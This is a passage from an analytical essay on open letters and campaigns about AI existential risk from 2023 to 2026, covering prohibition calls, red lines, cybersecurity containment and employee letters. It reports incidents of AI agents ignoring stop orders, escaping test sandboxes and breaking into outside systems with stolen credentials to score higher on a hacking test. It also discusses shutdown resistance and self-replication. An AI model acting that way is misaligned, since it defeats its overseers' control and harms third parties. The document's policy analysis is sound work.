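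*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, concedes that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms. As a simpler alternative to the advertising theory, it suggests that ChatGPT attracted investment and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction.

Neither theory explains why the academics signed. Hinton had left Google, and most of the professors on the list do not sell AI models. Motives also prove little about whether the warning is true, since companies could have commercial reasons to dismiss it, as Meta did.

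### A risk without a number

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained that much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" (quoted in AI Now Institute, *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*, 2023). The statement does not estimate the risk or explain how extinction would happen.

Signatories and others have since given numerical estimates, which are judgements rather than measurements. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5 per cent. Amodei put the chance of catastrophic consequences at 25 per cent in September 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). That figure included severe job disruption and dangerous misuse, so it isn't an estimate of extinction risk.

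Estimates of the risk vary so much partly because the usual argument depends on several steps. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, divides it into three and criticises each: AI improves itself explosively, it becomes superintelligent, and its aims turn out to be lethal to us. Someone who gives each step a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 12.5 per cent chance of disaster (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), while someone who gives each step 10 per cent gets 0.1 per cent. Two reasonable people can therefore differ by a factor of more than a hundred overall while differing by only a factor of five on each step. The calculation can also understate the risk, because AI might cause extinction without an intelligence explosion.

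The best reply is a stronger version of the home-insurance argument from 2015. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay answering *Nature*'s editorial, defends the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. To dismiss the risk, critics would have to show that it is extremely small, and calling it speculative does not show that.

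This is a convincing case for taking the risk seriously, but a less convincing one for ranking it with nuclear war. Multiplying a tiny, invented probability by eight billion people can make any risk look like an emergency. Nobody has a measured frequency for a nuclear war that causes extinction either, but we know that the warheads exist and what they do to a city. In 2023 the comparable step for AI, a system acting against its operators in the real world, was mostly theoretical.

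The concern is less theoretical now. Krueger describes how an AI agent deleted a Meta safety director's e-mails in bulk while she repeatedly told it to stop. Such incidents strengthen one step in the argument for extinction risk, the claim that developers can't reliably control what they build. They don't show that an AI system could defeat everyone who tried to shut it down.

### What officials did with it

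Politicians responded to the sentence within days. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared it and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The White House press secretary, asked about it, said only that the country must mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November, and Krueger joined the founding team of the government's AI safety institute as a research director.

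The statement probably helped make extinction a subject that heads of government could mention without embarrassment. ChatGPT and the pause letter had also contributed to this change, so nobody can say how much of it was due to the statement. The effect also had limits. A House of Lords committee later judged fears about human extinction exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers, although it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. In the United States, the Trump administration has tried to scrap most state regulation of AI. In March 2026, Krueger concluded that the world had not listened.

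Some signatories have since made firmer demands. A 2026 article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu calls mandatory standards for developing frontier models necessary. In January 2026 the Center for AI Safety's page still had the statement's original 22 words, and it still listed Mira Murati as OpenAI's chief technology officer and Mustafa Suleyman as head of Inflection AI, jobs both had left in 2024.

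## Calls for prohibitions and international rules, 2025 to 2026

The 2023 sentence on extinction named a priority but made no specific request. Since September 2025, some of its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, have signed three texts with much firmer demands. The texts call for international red lines for AI, a prohibition on superintelligence, and tighter containment of models that can hack into computers.

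### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". Its preamble lists fears that range from people becoming economically obsolete to human extinction. The statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, an aim similar to the Center for AI Safety's in 2023.

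Only governments could impose such a prohibition, but the signatories don't address any government or suggest a law, a penalty or a starting date. It is also unclear exactly what they want to prohibit. The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only that it can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at programming, mathematics and legal research but was a poor judge of character might meet the announcement's definition years before the preamble's.

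Supporters also disagree about what to call the demand. In the same announcement, Russell writes that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures, while Max Tegmark says that experts "want to ban it". Russell has a point, because governments similarly forbid companies to sell a new medicine until they have shown that it is safe. Drug companies can meet that requirement by running trials, but the statement would amount to a ban if nobody could meet its two conditions.

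The first signatories came from both sides of American politics. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes the presence of the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to President Trump's movement while his staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Other signatories included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the pope and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

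The list began with a few hundred names. FLI counted more than 15,000 on launch day, almost 65,000 by the end of the month and 134,015 by June 2026. The statement's own page has shown a lower total of 71,390, which includes 5,000 people who signed a copy of the petition run by Ekō, a campaign group. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, forum user plex (2025) guessed that Ekō checks its signatories less thoroughly. The total is a fair sign of public interest, but readers have to go through the names to find out how many experts agree.

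### Who would judge?

The signatories do not specify who would decide whether scientists agree. AI researchers are the obvious people to ask, but many work for companies that would profit once the prohibition ended. A panel of independent academics would avoid that conflict of interest but lose many of the people who know frontier models best. The signatories also do not define "broad". A threshold of 95 per cent could allow a small minority to keep the prohibition in place for ever, while a threshold of two-thirds could allow the majority to lift it over the objections of the researchers most worried about extinction.

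Any panel would also need evidence, and it may be impossible to get good evidence without building superintelligence first. Engineers can often judge a machine before building it at full size, for example by testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel, because they understand how the small version relates to the large one. In his comment on the statement, Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", and proving that a design meets this standard would not require anyone to build a dangerous system. However, the 2015 research priorities had already explained why it is hard to prove things about systems that learn.

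The alternative is to test weaker systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. A weak system might behave well only because it could not get away with misbehaving, so its good behaviour would be little evidence of how a more capable system would act. If that's right, researchers who insist on direct evidence would never be satisfied, and the prohibition would be permanent in practice.

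The word "will" makes the condition stricter still. A company might know a safe method and skip it to beat a rival, so scientists who agree that superintelligence *will* be safe must trust the builders as well as the method. Five months later, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles for AI from a coalition that included FLI, made a nearly identical demand but required scientists to agree only that developers *can* build superintelligence safely. A laboratory result might satisfy that version even if every company ignored it.

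### What the public wants

FLI published a national American poll alongside the statement. According to Hardin, 64 per cent of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. A commenter under plex's post quoted a summary of the poll with slightly different wording, including "superhuman AI" and "fast, unregulated development". The 5 per cent figure partly depends on the description, since few people will support anything called "unregulated".

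Tegmark concluded from that figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This doesn't follow, because the other 95 per cent includes anyone who wants fast progress with light regulation and anyone with no opinion. The 64 per cent figure is much better evidence for FLI's case, since it concerns roughly what the signatories demand.

A March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters for the Pro-Human AI Declaration used wording closer to the statement's. According to the declaration's website, 69 per cent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, 9 per cent disagreed, and the remaining 22 per cent took neither side. The question did not mention any drawbacks of a prohibition. A harder question would ask whether people would still agree if the prohibition delayed new medicines by ten years, or if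 China refused to join.

These polls also leave open which public has to agree. Superintelligence would affect every country, and Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. Public opinion would be hard to measure in countries without free elections or a free press. The two conditions, scientific agreement and public buy-in, also overlap more than they seem to. If most people who object to superintelligence want to wait until scientists agree, many would presumably drop their objection once they did. Public buy-in would then be a separate obstacle mainly because of people with other worries, such as losing their jobs.

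Major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House describe FLI's work as "doomerism" that will slow innovation and let China win, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. The concern about China is a good argument against a prohibition in only one country. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

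### What a prohibition would take

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cite the Statement on Superintelligence and propose a treaty to put its demand into effect. Under their plan, published in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would restrict training, chips and research for as long as necessary, potentially for decades. The plan resembles the one that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became known through his work at the institute, published in *Time* in 2023, but it is far more detailed.

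Scher and colleagues measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The coalition would forbid runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is low enough to stop work on general-purpose models far weaker than superintelligence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so people could keep using it, but no company could train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues accept this because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

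The coalition could enforce the limit because frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Anyone keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips together, or the equivalent, would have to house them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

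If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a rough but realistic figure, 16 chips would take two years to reach the upper limit and about a week to reach the lower one. A small laboratory could therefore carry out a run that legally needed approval without the inspectors noticing. This gap is probably tolerable, since such a run would be only a hundredth of the forbidden size.

Limits on training and chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. The paper uses an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the limit in just over four years, and people might eventually be able to train dangerous models on home computers. Efficiency can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's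 language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Scher and colleagues want governments to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, while allowing work on narrower systems such as self-driving cars. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think governments could enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. Yann LeCun's objection to the six-month pause, that governments should regulate products and leave research alone, applies much more strongly to this plan.

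The authors also acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI systems and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and impose losses on industry and financial markets. It would also give governments powers they could abuse. The authors reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a worse threat to freedom. That reply is strong if superintelligence is a few years away, but weaker if it is fifty years away, because governments would then be monitoring researchers for decades before the danger was close.

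Their proposal for who would judge is also less democratic than the statement. An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and governments have controls against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They do not list public buy-in as a condition.

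Signing the Statement on Superintelligence did not mean endorsing this treaty, and some signatories would surely reject its restrictions on research. Its drafters admit that the political will does not exist, and they propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence between governments. There has since been some interest in such preparation. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 employees of the leading companies asked the American government for help with a plan to slow AI down.

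### Red lines by the end of 2026

Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, a month before the Statement on Superintelligence came out. The call is the only one of the three texts with a deadline. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, "ensuring they are operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

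Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised the call with Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) listed more than 200 people and 70 organisations as signatories at the launch, and over 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed. The organisers accept only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", so their list is much shorter than FLI's. Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds AI models, signed as an organisation. Jackson (2025) noted in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had not joined. All three had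 signed earlier letters, none of which asked for a binding international agreement in this way.

The organisers do not endorse any particular red line, because they want scientists and diplomats to define them. The website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives ten examples:

| Subject | What governments would forbid |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Letting AI launch them or take critical command decisions |
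| Autonomous weapons | Killing people without meaningful human control and clear accountability |
| Surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance |
| Impersonation | AI that tricks users into thinking it is human |
| Children | AI that generates child sexual abuse material or manipulates minors |
| Persuasion | Manipulating large populations with AI that persuades better than human experts |
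| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that helps people develop them |
| Self-replication | AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without human authorisation |
| Shutdown | AI that people cannot switch off at once if they lose control of it |

Some of these lines would be fairly easy to draw. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and many countries already prosecute people for making sexual images of children. The line on weapons of mass destruction is harder to draw, because a chatbot that explains ordinary chemistry also helps a would-be poisoner a little, and someone has to decide how much help to allow.

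The lines on self-replication and shutdown are harder still. A model that can use a computer well can probably copy files, including its own. If "capable of" means that the model could copy itself given the chance, the line might forbid many useful AI agents. If it means that the model could do so despite its developer's security, an inspector would have to test the security as well as the model. The rule on shutdown concerns what happens after people have lost control. Inspectors can check that an off switch works on a system that doesn't resist shutdown, but that does not show that it would work on one that does. The 2015 research priorities had already called for work on this problem.

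The demand is also much more ambitious than the organisers' plan for achieving it. They hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would define a set of them. By the end of the year, they hoped for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. Even if the whole plan succeeded, negotiations would at most have been launched by then, and the call's deadline for an operational agreement with enforcement would be missed.

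The organisers report steady but modest progress. In six months they held six workshops in five countries and dealt with diplomats from more than twenty countries. They write that the same six dangers, including offensive hacking, loss of control and mass manipulation, came up "independently" at every workshop. This agreement is weaker evidence because the organisers ran the workshops themselves and all six dangers were already among the campaign's examples. The participants may have been responding to those examples.

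Governments had adopted a few partial rules before the campaign began. UNESCO's 193 member states agreed in a non-binding 2021 recommendation that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The European Union bans certain uses of AI in its market. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, though it regulates conduct in general terms rather than the technology itself.

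A year after the launch, governments were still discussing the problem. In September 2026, world leaders at the UN called for the superintelligence race to slow down. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wrote that the situation "requires practical solutions". The red line that diplomats have negotiated longest, on autonomous weapons, will miss the deadline because the expert group in Geneva has two more years to draft a text.

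The organisers take encouragement from earlier treaties. Their best example is the 1997 convention on chemical weapons, which created a body of inspectors who have since overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That total excludes any undeclared stockpiles, but inspectors can at least count and burn chemical weapons. AI models are harder to inspect, because a company can copy a forbidden model onto a drive and delete the original before an inspector sees it. Chips are scarce and physical, so the convention's method would work better for them, which is why Scher and colleagues built their treaty around them.

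The organisers also cite the treaty against landmines, which countries agreed on without the largest military powers. The treaty is a poor model for most red lines on AI behaviour, because American and Chinese companies build most frontier models. A coalition of smaller countries could still ban models that crossed a red line from their markets. That would put pressure on companies that wanted to sell there, but it would not stop them from using a dangerous model at home.

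### Keeping hackers offline

The most specific of the three texts came last. Scientists published it on 13 October 2026, after several AI companies had disclosed that models under test had escaped poorly isolated environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), they make three recommendations:

1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should immediately adopt reliable containment systems, and should disconnect these models from the internet by default at first. Security engineers call this airgapping.
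2. Governments and experts should help to establish an international body that sets standards for safer ways of connecting models to the outside world. It should also record failures of containment.
3. Organisations must report such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

The website listed 420 signatories soon after launch and 499 by 19 October, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). When the list stood at 463, dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported that the signatories came from 34 countries. Many are professors of computer security, such as Dan Boneh of Stanford and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon, so they have direct expertise in the letter's subject. Two others lead research at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking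 incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026).

Without taking sides, the signatories write that one can see the incidents as evidence that alignment matters or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", and they want work on both. Alignment work aims to make a model less likely to attack anyone, while containment aims to keep it from reaching a target if it tries. Containment is more useful in the short run, because engineers already know how to disconnect a computer and nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's behaviour.

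LeCun did not sign. According to the news site Arab48 (2026), which cites Reuters, he regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures and does not think they are evidence of existential risk. This disagreement is much milder than his attack on the pause letter. The signatories' recommendations do not mention extinction, and he could support airgapping as a way to prevent the engineering failures he describes.

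Toby Walsh, who announced the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons with Russell, did sign. He told Australia's public broadcaster that basic measures, such as disconnecting the test environment and giving models fewer permissions, would have prevented some of the breaches. He compared the proposed body to aviation accident investigators, who study each crash so that the whole industry can learn from it. He also said countries could share reports without adopting the same regulations.

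The comparison with aviation works well for the third recommendation. A company that discovers a breach has a reason to keep quiet, and its competitors may then repeat the mistake. But airlines also report accidents because they have to, and because a crash is hard to hide. The signatories write that organisations "must" report, without saying who would compel them or what would happen to a company that didn't. Arab48 notes that publishing the letter gives the body no legal authority. A laboratory might also be the only one that knows about its own failure.

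The first recommendation is precise about testing but much vaguer about products. A company can test a model's hacking skills offline on copies of real systems, but it can't easily sell an offline model, because customers reach models over the internet and often want them to browse or send messages. The letter also doesn't define "cyber-capable". If the term covers every model that can find and exploit a software flaw, it probably covers most frontier models, and airgapping all of them would disrupt the industry more than the pause proposed in 2023 would have.

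The signatories probably intend something narrower. They discuss how much freedom to give "internet-connected" models, so they must expect companies to keep some models online, and they describe airgapping as a starting point until the international body sets standards for safer connections. A threshold would have helped, such as a score on a standard hacking test above which a model must stay offline. Their demand is still easier to check than most in this field, because an inspector can establish whether a test machine is connected to the internet, while no one can yet establish whether a model is safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", as the pause letter required.

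Some governments were already considering a related idea. In September 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed with his counterparts in the G7, a group of rich democracies, whether to create a technology stability board to evaluate models. The board was separate from the scientists' proposal, and in October it was also only a proposal.

### From signatures to campaigns

Scientists wrote the letter on cybersecurity largely for developers and officials, but other groups use signed texts to build a political movement. The best example is the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI and a coalition of American organisations launched on 4 March 2026. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that they wrote it in several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union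 SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen. By November 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed.

The declaration contains 33 principles and considers only human interests. It repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence and adds many others, on subjects from monopolies to addictive chatbots. Some are as vague as the vaguest Asilomar principles of 2017. For example, a company could claim that anything it openly does meets the principle that AI development should prioritise "creating authentic value". Other principles would be easy to turn into law, such as those requiring companies to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work and to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, or the call for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

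Members of such a broad coalition can agree on a list of principles more easily than on the reasons for it. One supporter, from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace the human person and the family. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American federation of unions, supported "the spirit" of the principles and published a supplement asking for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. The supplement let the institute sign without implying full agreement, as footnotes did for some signatories of the Russell–Einstein manifesto.

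FLI also tried to reach people who don't follow debates in Washington. Shortly before launching the declaration, it started an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a budget of up to $8 million. Ekō put the declaration's preamble and some of its principles on a petition page, *Say No To Reckless AI*, where visitors can "sign the declaration". The statement they sign is much shorter. They call on governments and companies to protect human dignity, creativity and work, and to hold powerful AI companies accountable. Someone could agree with all of that and still oppose a prohibition on superintelligence, so counting these signatories as supporters of the full declaration would be misleading.

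The Center for AI Safety, whose one-sentence statement in 2023 left out policies, has also changed its approach. The signatories of its newer statement "call for a global slowdown through international agreements", and the centre has recruited YouTube presenters with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers to promote it, according to Team Human's *#TeamHuman*. The form asks American signatories for a postal code so that the campaign can send each signature to their representative in Congress. Politicians may pay more attention to several thousand of their own voters than to a list of famous scientists.

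ControlAI, a British campaign group, asks legislators to sign its calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Signing is easy for them, as California's unanimous votes for the Asilomar principles showed. But a legislator who signs can also introduce a bill or vote for one, and her constituents can later check whether she did.

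## Letters by employees of AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Many employees of frontier companies have signed letters organised by others. Some have also written to their own employers or to the government about their work. These letters need to be read slightly differently, because employees can know things that professors can't, and can lose their jobs for disclosing them. An employee may, for example, have seen an unreleased model fail a safety test or watched a manager cut the testing short.

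Many employees also own shares in their company, which makes their motives harder to judge. An employee who criticises her company may lower the value of her shares, which makes her criticism more credible. But if she asks for rules that would slow every company equally, she risks much less, and she may gain if her company is ahead.

### A right to warn

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had stopped trusting OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused. Quartz reported that he gave up his equity so that he could speak openly. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, left the company that month. OpenAI responded to safety concerns by setting up a new committee, but many of its members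 already sat on the company's board, according to VentureBeat.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI by TIME's count, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The signatories argue that companies know far more than anyone else about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Employees could share it instead, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help much, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worry the signatories don't involve breaking the law.

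They ask companies to commit to four things:

1. No agreement will forbid criticism of the company over risks, and the company will not punish such criticism by withholding money or shares that people have earned.
2. Current and former employees will have a way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and will be able to verify that it is anonymous.
3. Employees may also raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
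4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

These requests are unusually concrete. Anyone who reads an employment contract can see whether it forbids criticism. But the third has a large loophole, because a company could claim that almost anything about how it trains and tests its models is a trade secret. The fourth partly closes this loophole. In return, the signatories sensibly accept that once a company has an adequate anonymous channel, employees should use it before going public.

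Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who gave his name. Readers can't check an anonymous signature, so they have to trust the people who vouch for it. But the anonymity also supports the signatories' complaint, since all but one of those who could still lose their jobs withheld their names. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. They could not confirm what was happening inside OpenAI, but their support made it harder to dismiss the signatories as disgruntled staff.

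OpenAI had partly granted the first request before the letter appeared. In May, it said it would drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreements and release most former employees from it. That October, Anthropic promised not to use such clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. It also promised to let staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of the letter into law. It bars frontier companies from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The largest companies must also run an anonymous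 internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53 offers less protection than the signatories wanted. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem by chance may not qualify. It also does not protect someone who goes to the press after the authorities have ignored her, which was the purpose of the fourth request. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal whistleblower bill for AI workers in May 2025.

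### We Will Not Be Divided

The next letter concerned one customer, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Early in 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Anthropic refused. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

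In "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing both uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, they wrote that the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

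If Google refuses the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI accepts them, Google loses the contract and the Pentagon still gets what it wants, so Google has little reason to refuse. Each company has less to lose by refusing if it is confident that the other will refuse too. A list of employees' signatures can build some of that confidence, but it shows only the views of staff, not those of the executives who sign the contracts.

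The letter's signatories increased quickly, from nearly 50 at OpenAI and 175 at Google (The Decoder) to a total of nearly 900 by 10 March (Fortune, 2026). More than 100 people who worked on AI at Google also wrote to their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same limits on Gemini. Unlike the engineers who signed the 2018 weapons pledge, these employees made no promise about their own work, such as to resign if their companies gave in.

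The letter did not produce the united refusal that its signatories had asked for. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Sam Altman replied indirectly that it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. The letter did build some solidarity between the staff of rival companies. Employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a court filing, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic's legal challenge.

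### A request for brakes

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. They found a previously unknown software flaw that gave them internet access, and they used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, apparently to score higher on a test of hacking skills. A week later, on 28 July, employees of several frontier companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison).

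The employees who signed included senior figures such as Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who were hardly risking their jobs. Anthropic announced that it supported the petition, and OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Junior staff at other companies had less protection. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

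Unlike the 2024 letter, whose signatories were accusing their employers, this one is closer to a joint position of part of the industry. It is therefore weaker testimony against the companies but a better sign of what they might accept.

The signatories say that AI could create a "dramatically better future" but that this is not guaranteed. Their main worry is that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. If an AI system can do the research that produces its successor, each generation may speed up the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

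A made-up example shows why the speed-up alarms the signatories. If a company needed twelve months to produce a new model, and each model halved the time needed for the next, the second would take six months, the third would take three, and any number of later models would arrive within two years of the start. Real research would hit limits, such as a shortage of chips and experiments that can't be hurried. The signatories accept that the speed-up is hard to predict, but they see a "real risk" that AI's capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

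They say that companies, governments and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. They add that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everybody down together.

They then ask the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The government could grant this request without slowing AI development, since it would only have to support work on tools that might be used later. The request sets no date or budget, names no partner country, and includes no test for whether the tools work.

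Some journalists missed the distinction. Gold began a report for CNN by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI's pace. Nolan correctly reported that they did not want a slowdown yet, and quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said "they don't want a pause".

The signatories also don't explain what the tools would be. One candidate is a way for inspectors to check what a company's chips are doing. Research has found that the calculations inside a model can be repeated exactly if the company reports enough detail. An inspector could repeat a small sample of the reported calculations and compare the numbers, and a mismatch would suggest that the company had lied. This would not reveal chips that the company had never declared, so inspectors would also need to track hardware. Competitors would also need legal permission to agree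 on a slower pace, because antitrust law restricts such agreements.

### The price of signatures

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the statement clause by clause. He was glad it existed and thought the sentences on automated research were solid, but he called the statement as a whole "softpedaling". To criticise the opening sentence, he imagined engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing. He said people would close the bridge at once, and would not be impressed by a joint statement from the engineers that began by praising the better commutes the bridge might bring.

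He objects most sharply to the phrase "emerging risks", which he suspects the public will take to mean models that sometimes hack other companies, while the signatories mean machines that could wipe out humanity. He also doubts that better security or oversight could restrain a self-improving superintelligence. He thinks the sentence about buying time should have said that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

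The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published this criticism with his replies in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. He agrees that Soares's sentence is better and that the opening is too soft, but he thinks the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. He thinks the drafters could not have strengthened the text further without losing names, or gained names without weakening it. He admits that "emerging risks" is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and approves of the ambiguity. He sees the reference to existing work on monitoring model releases as a pitch to the White House. The Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models and would find extending a policy easier than adopting a new one.

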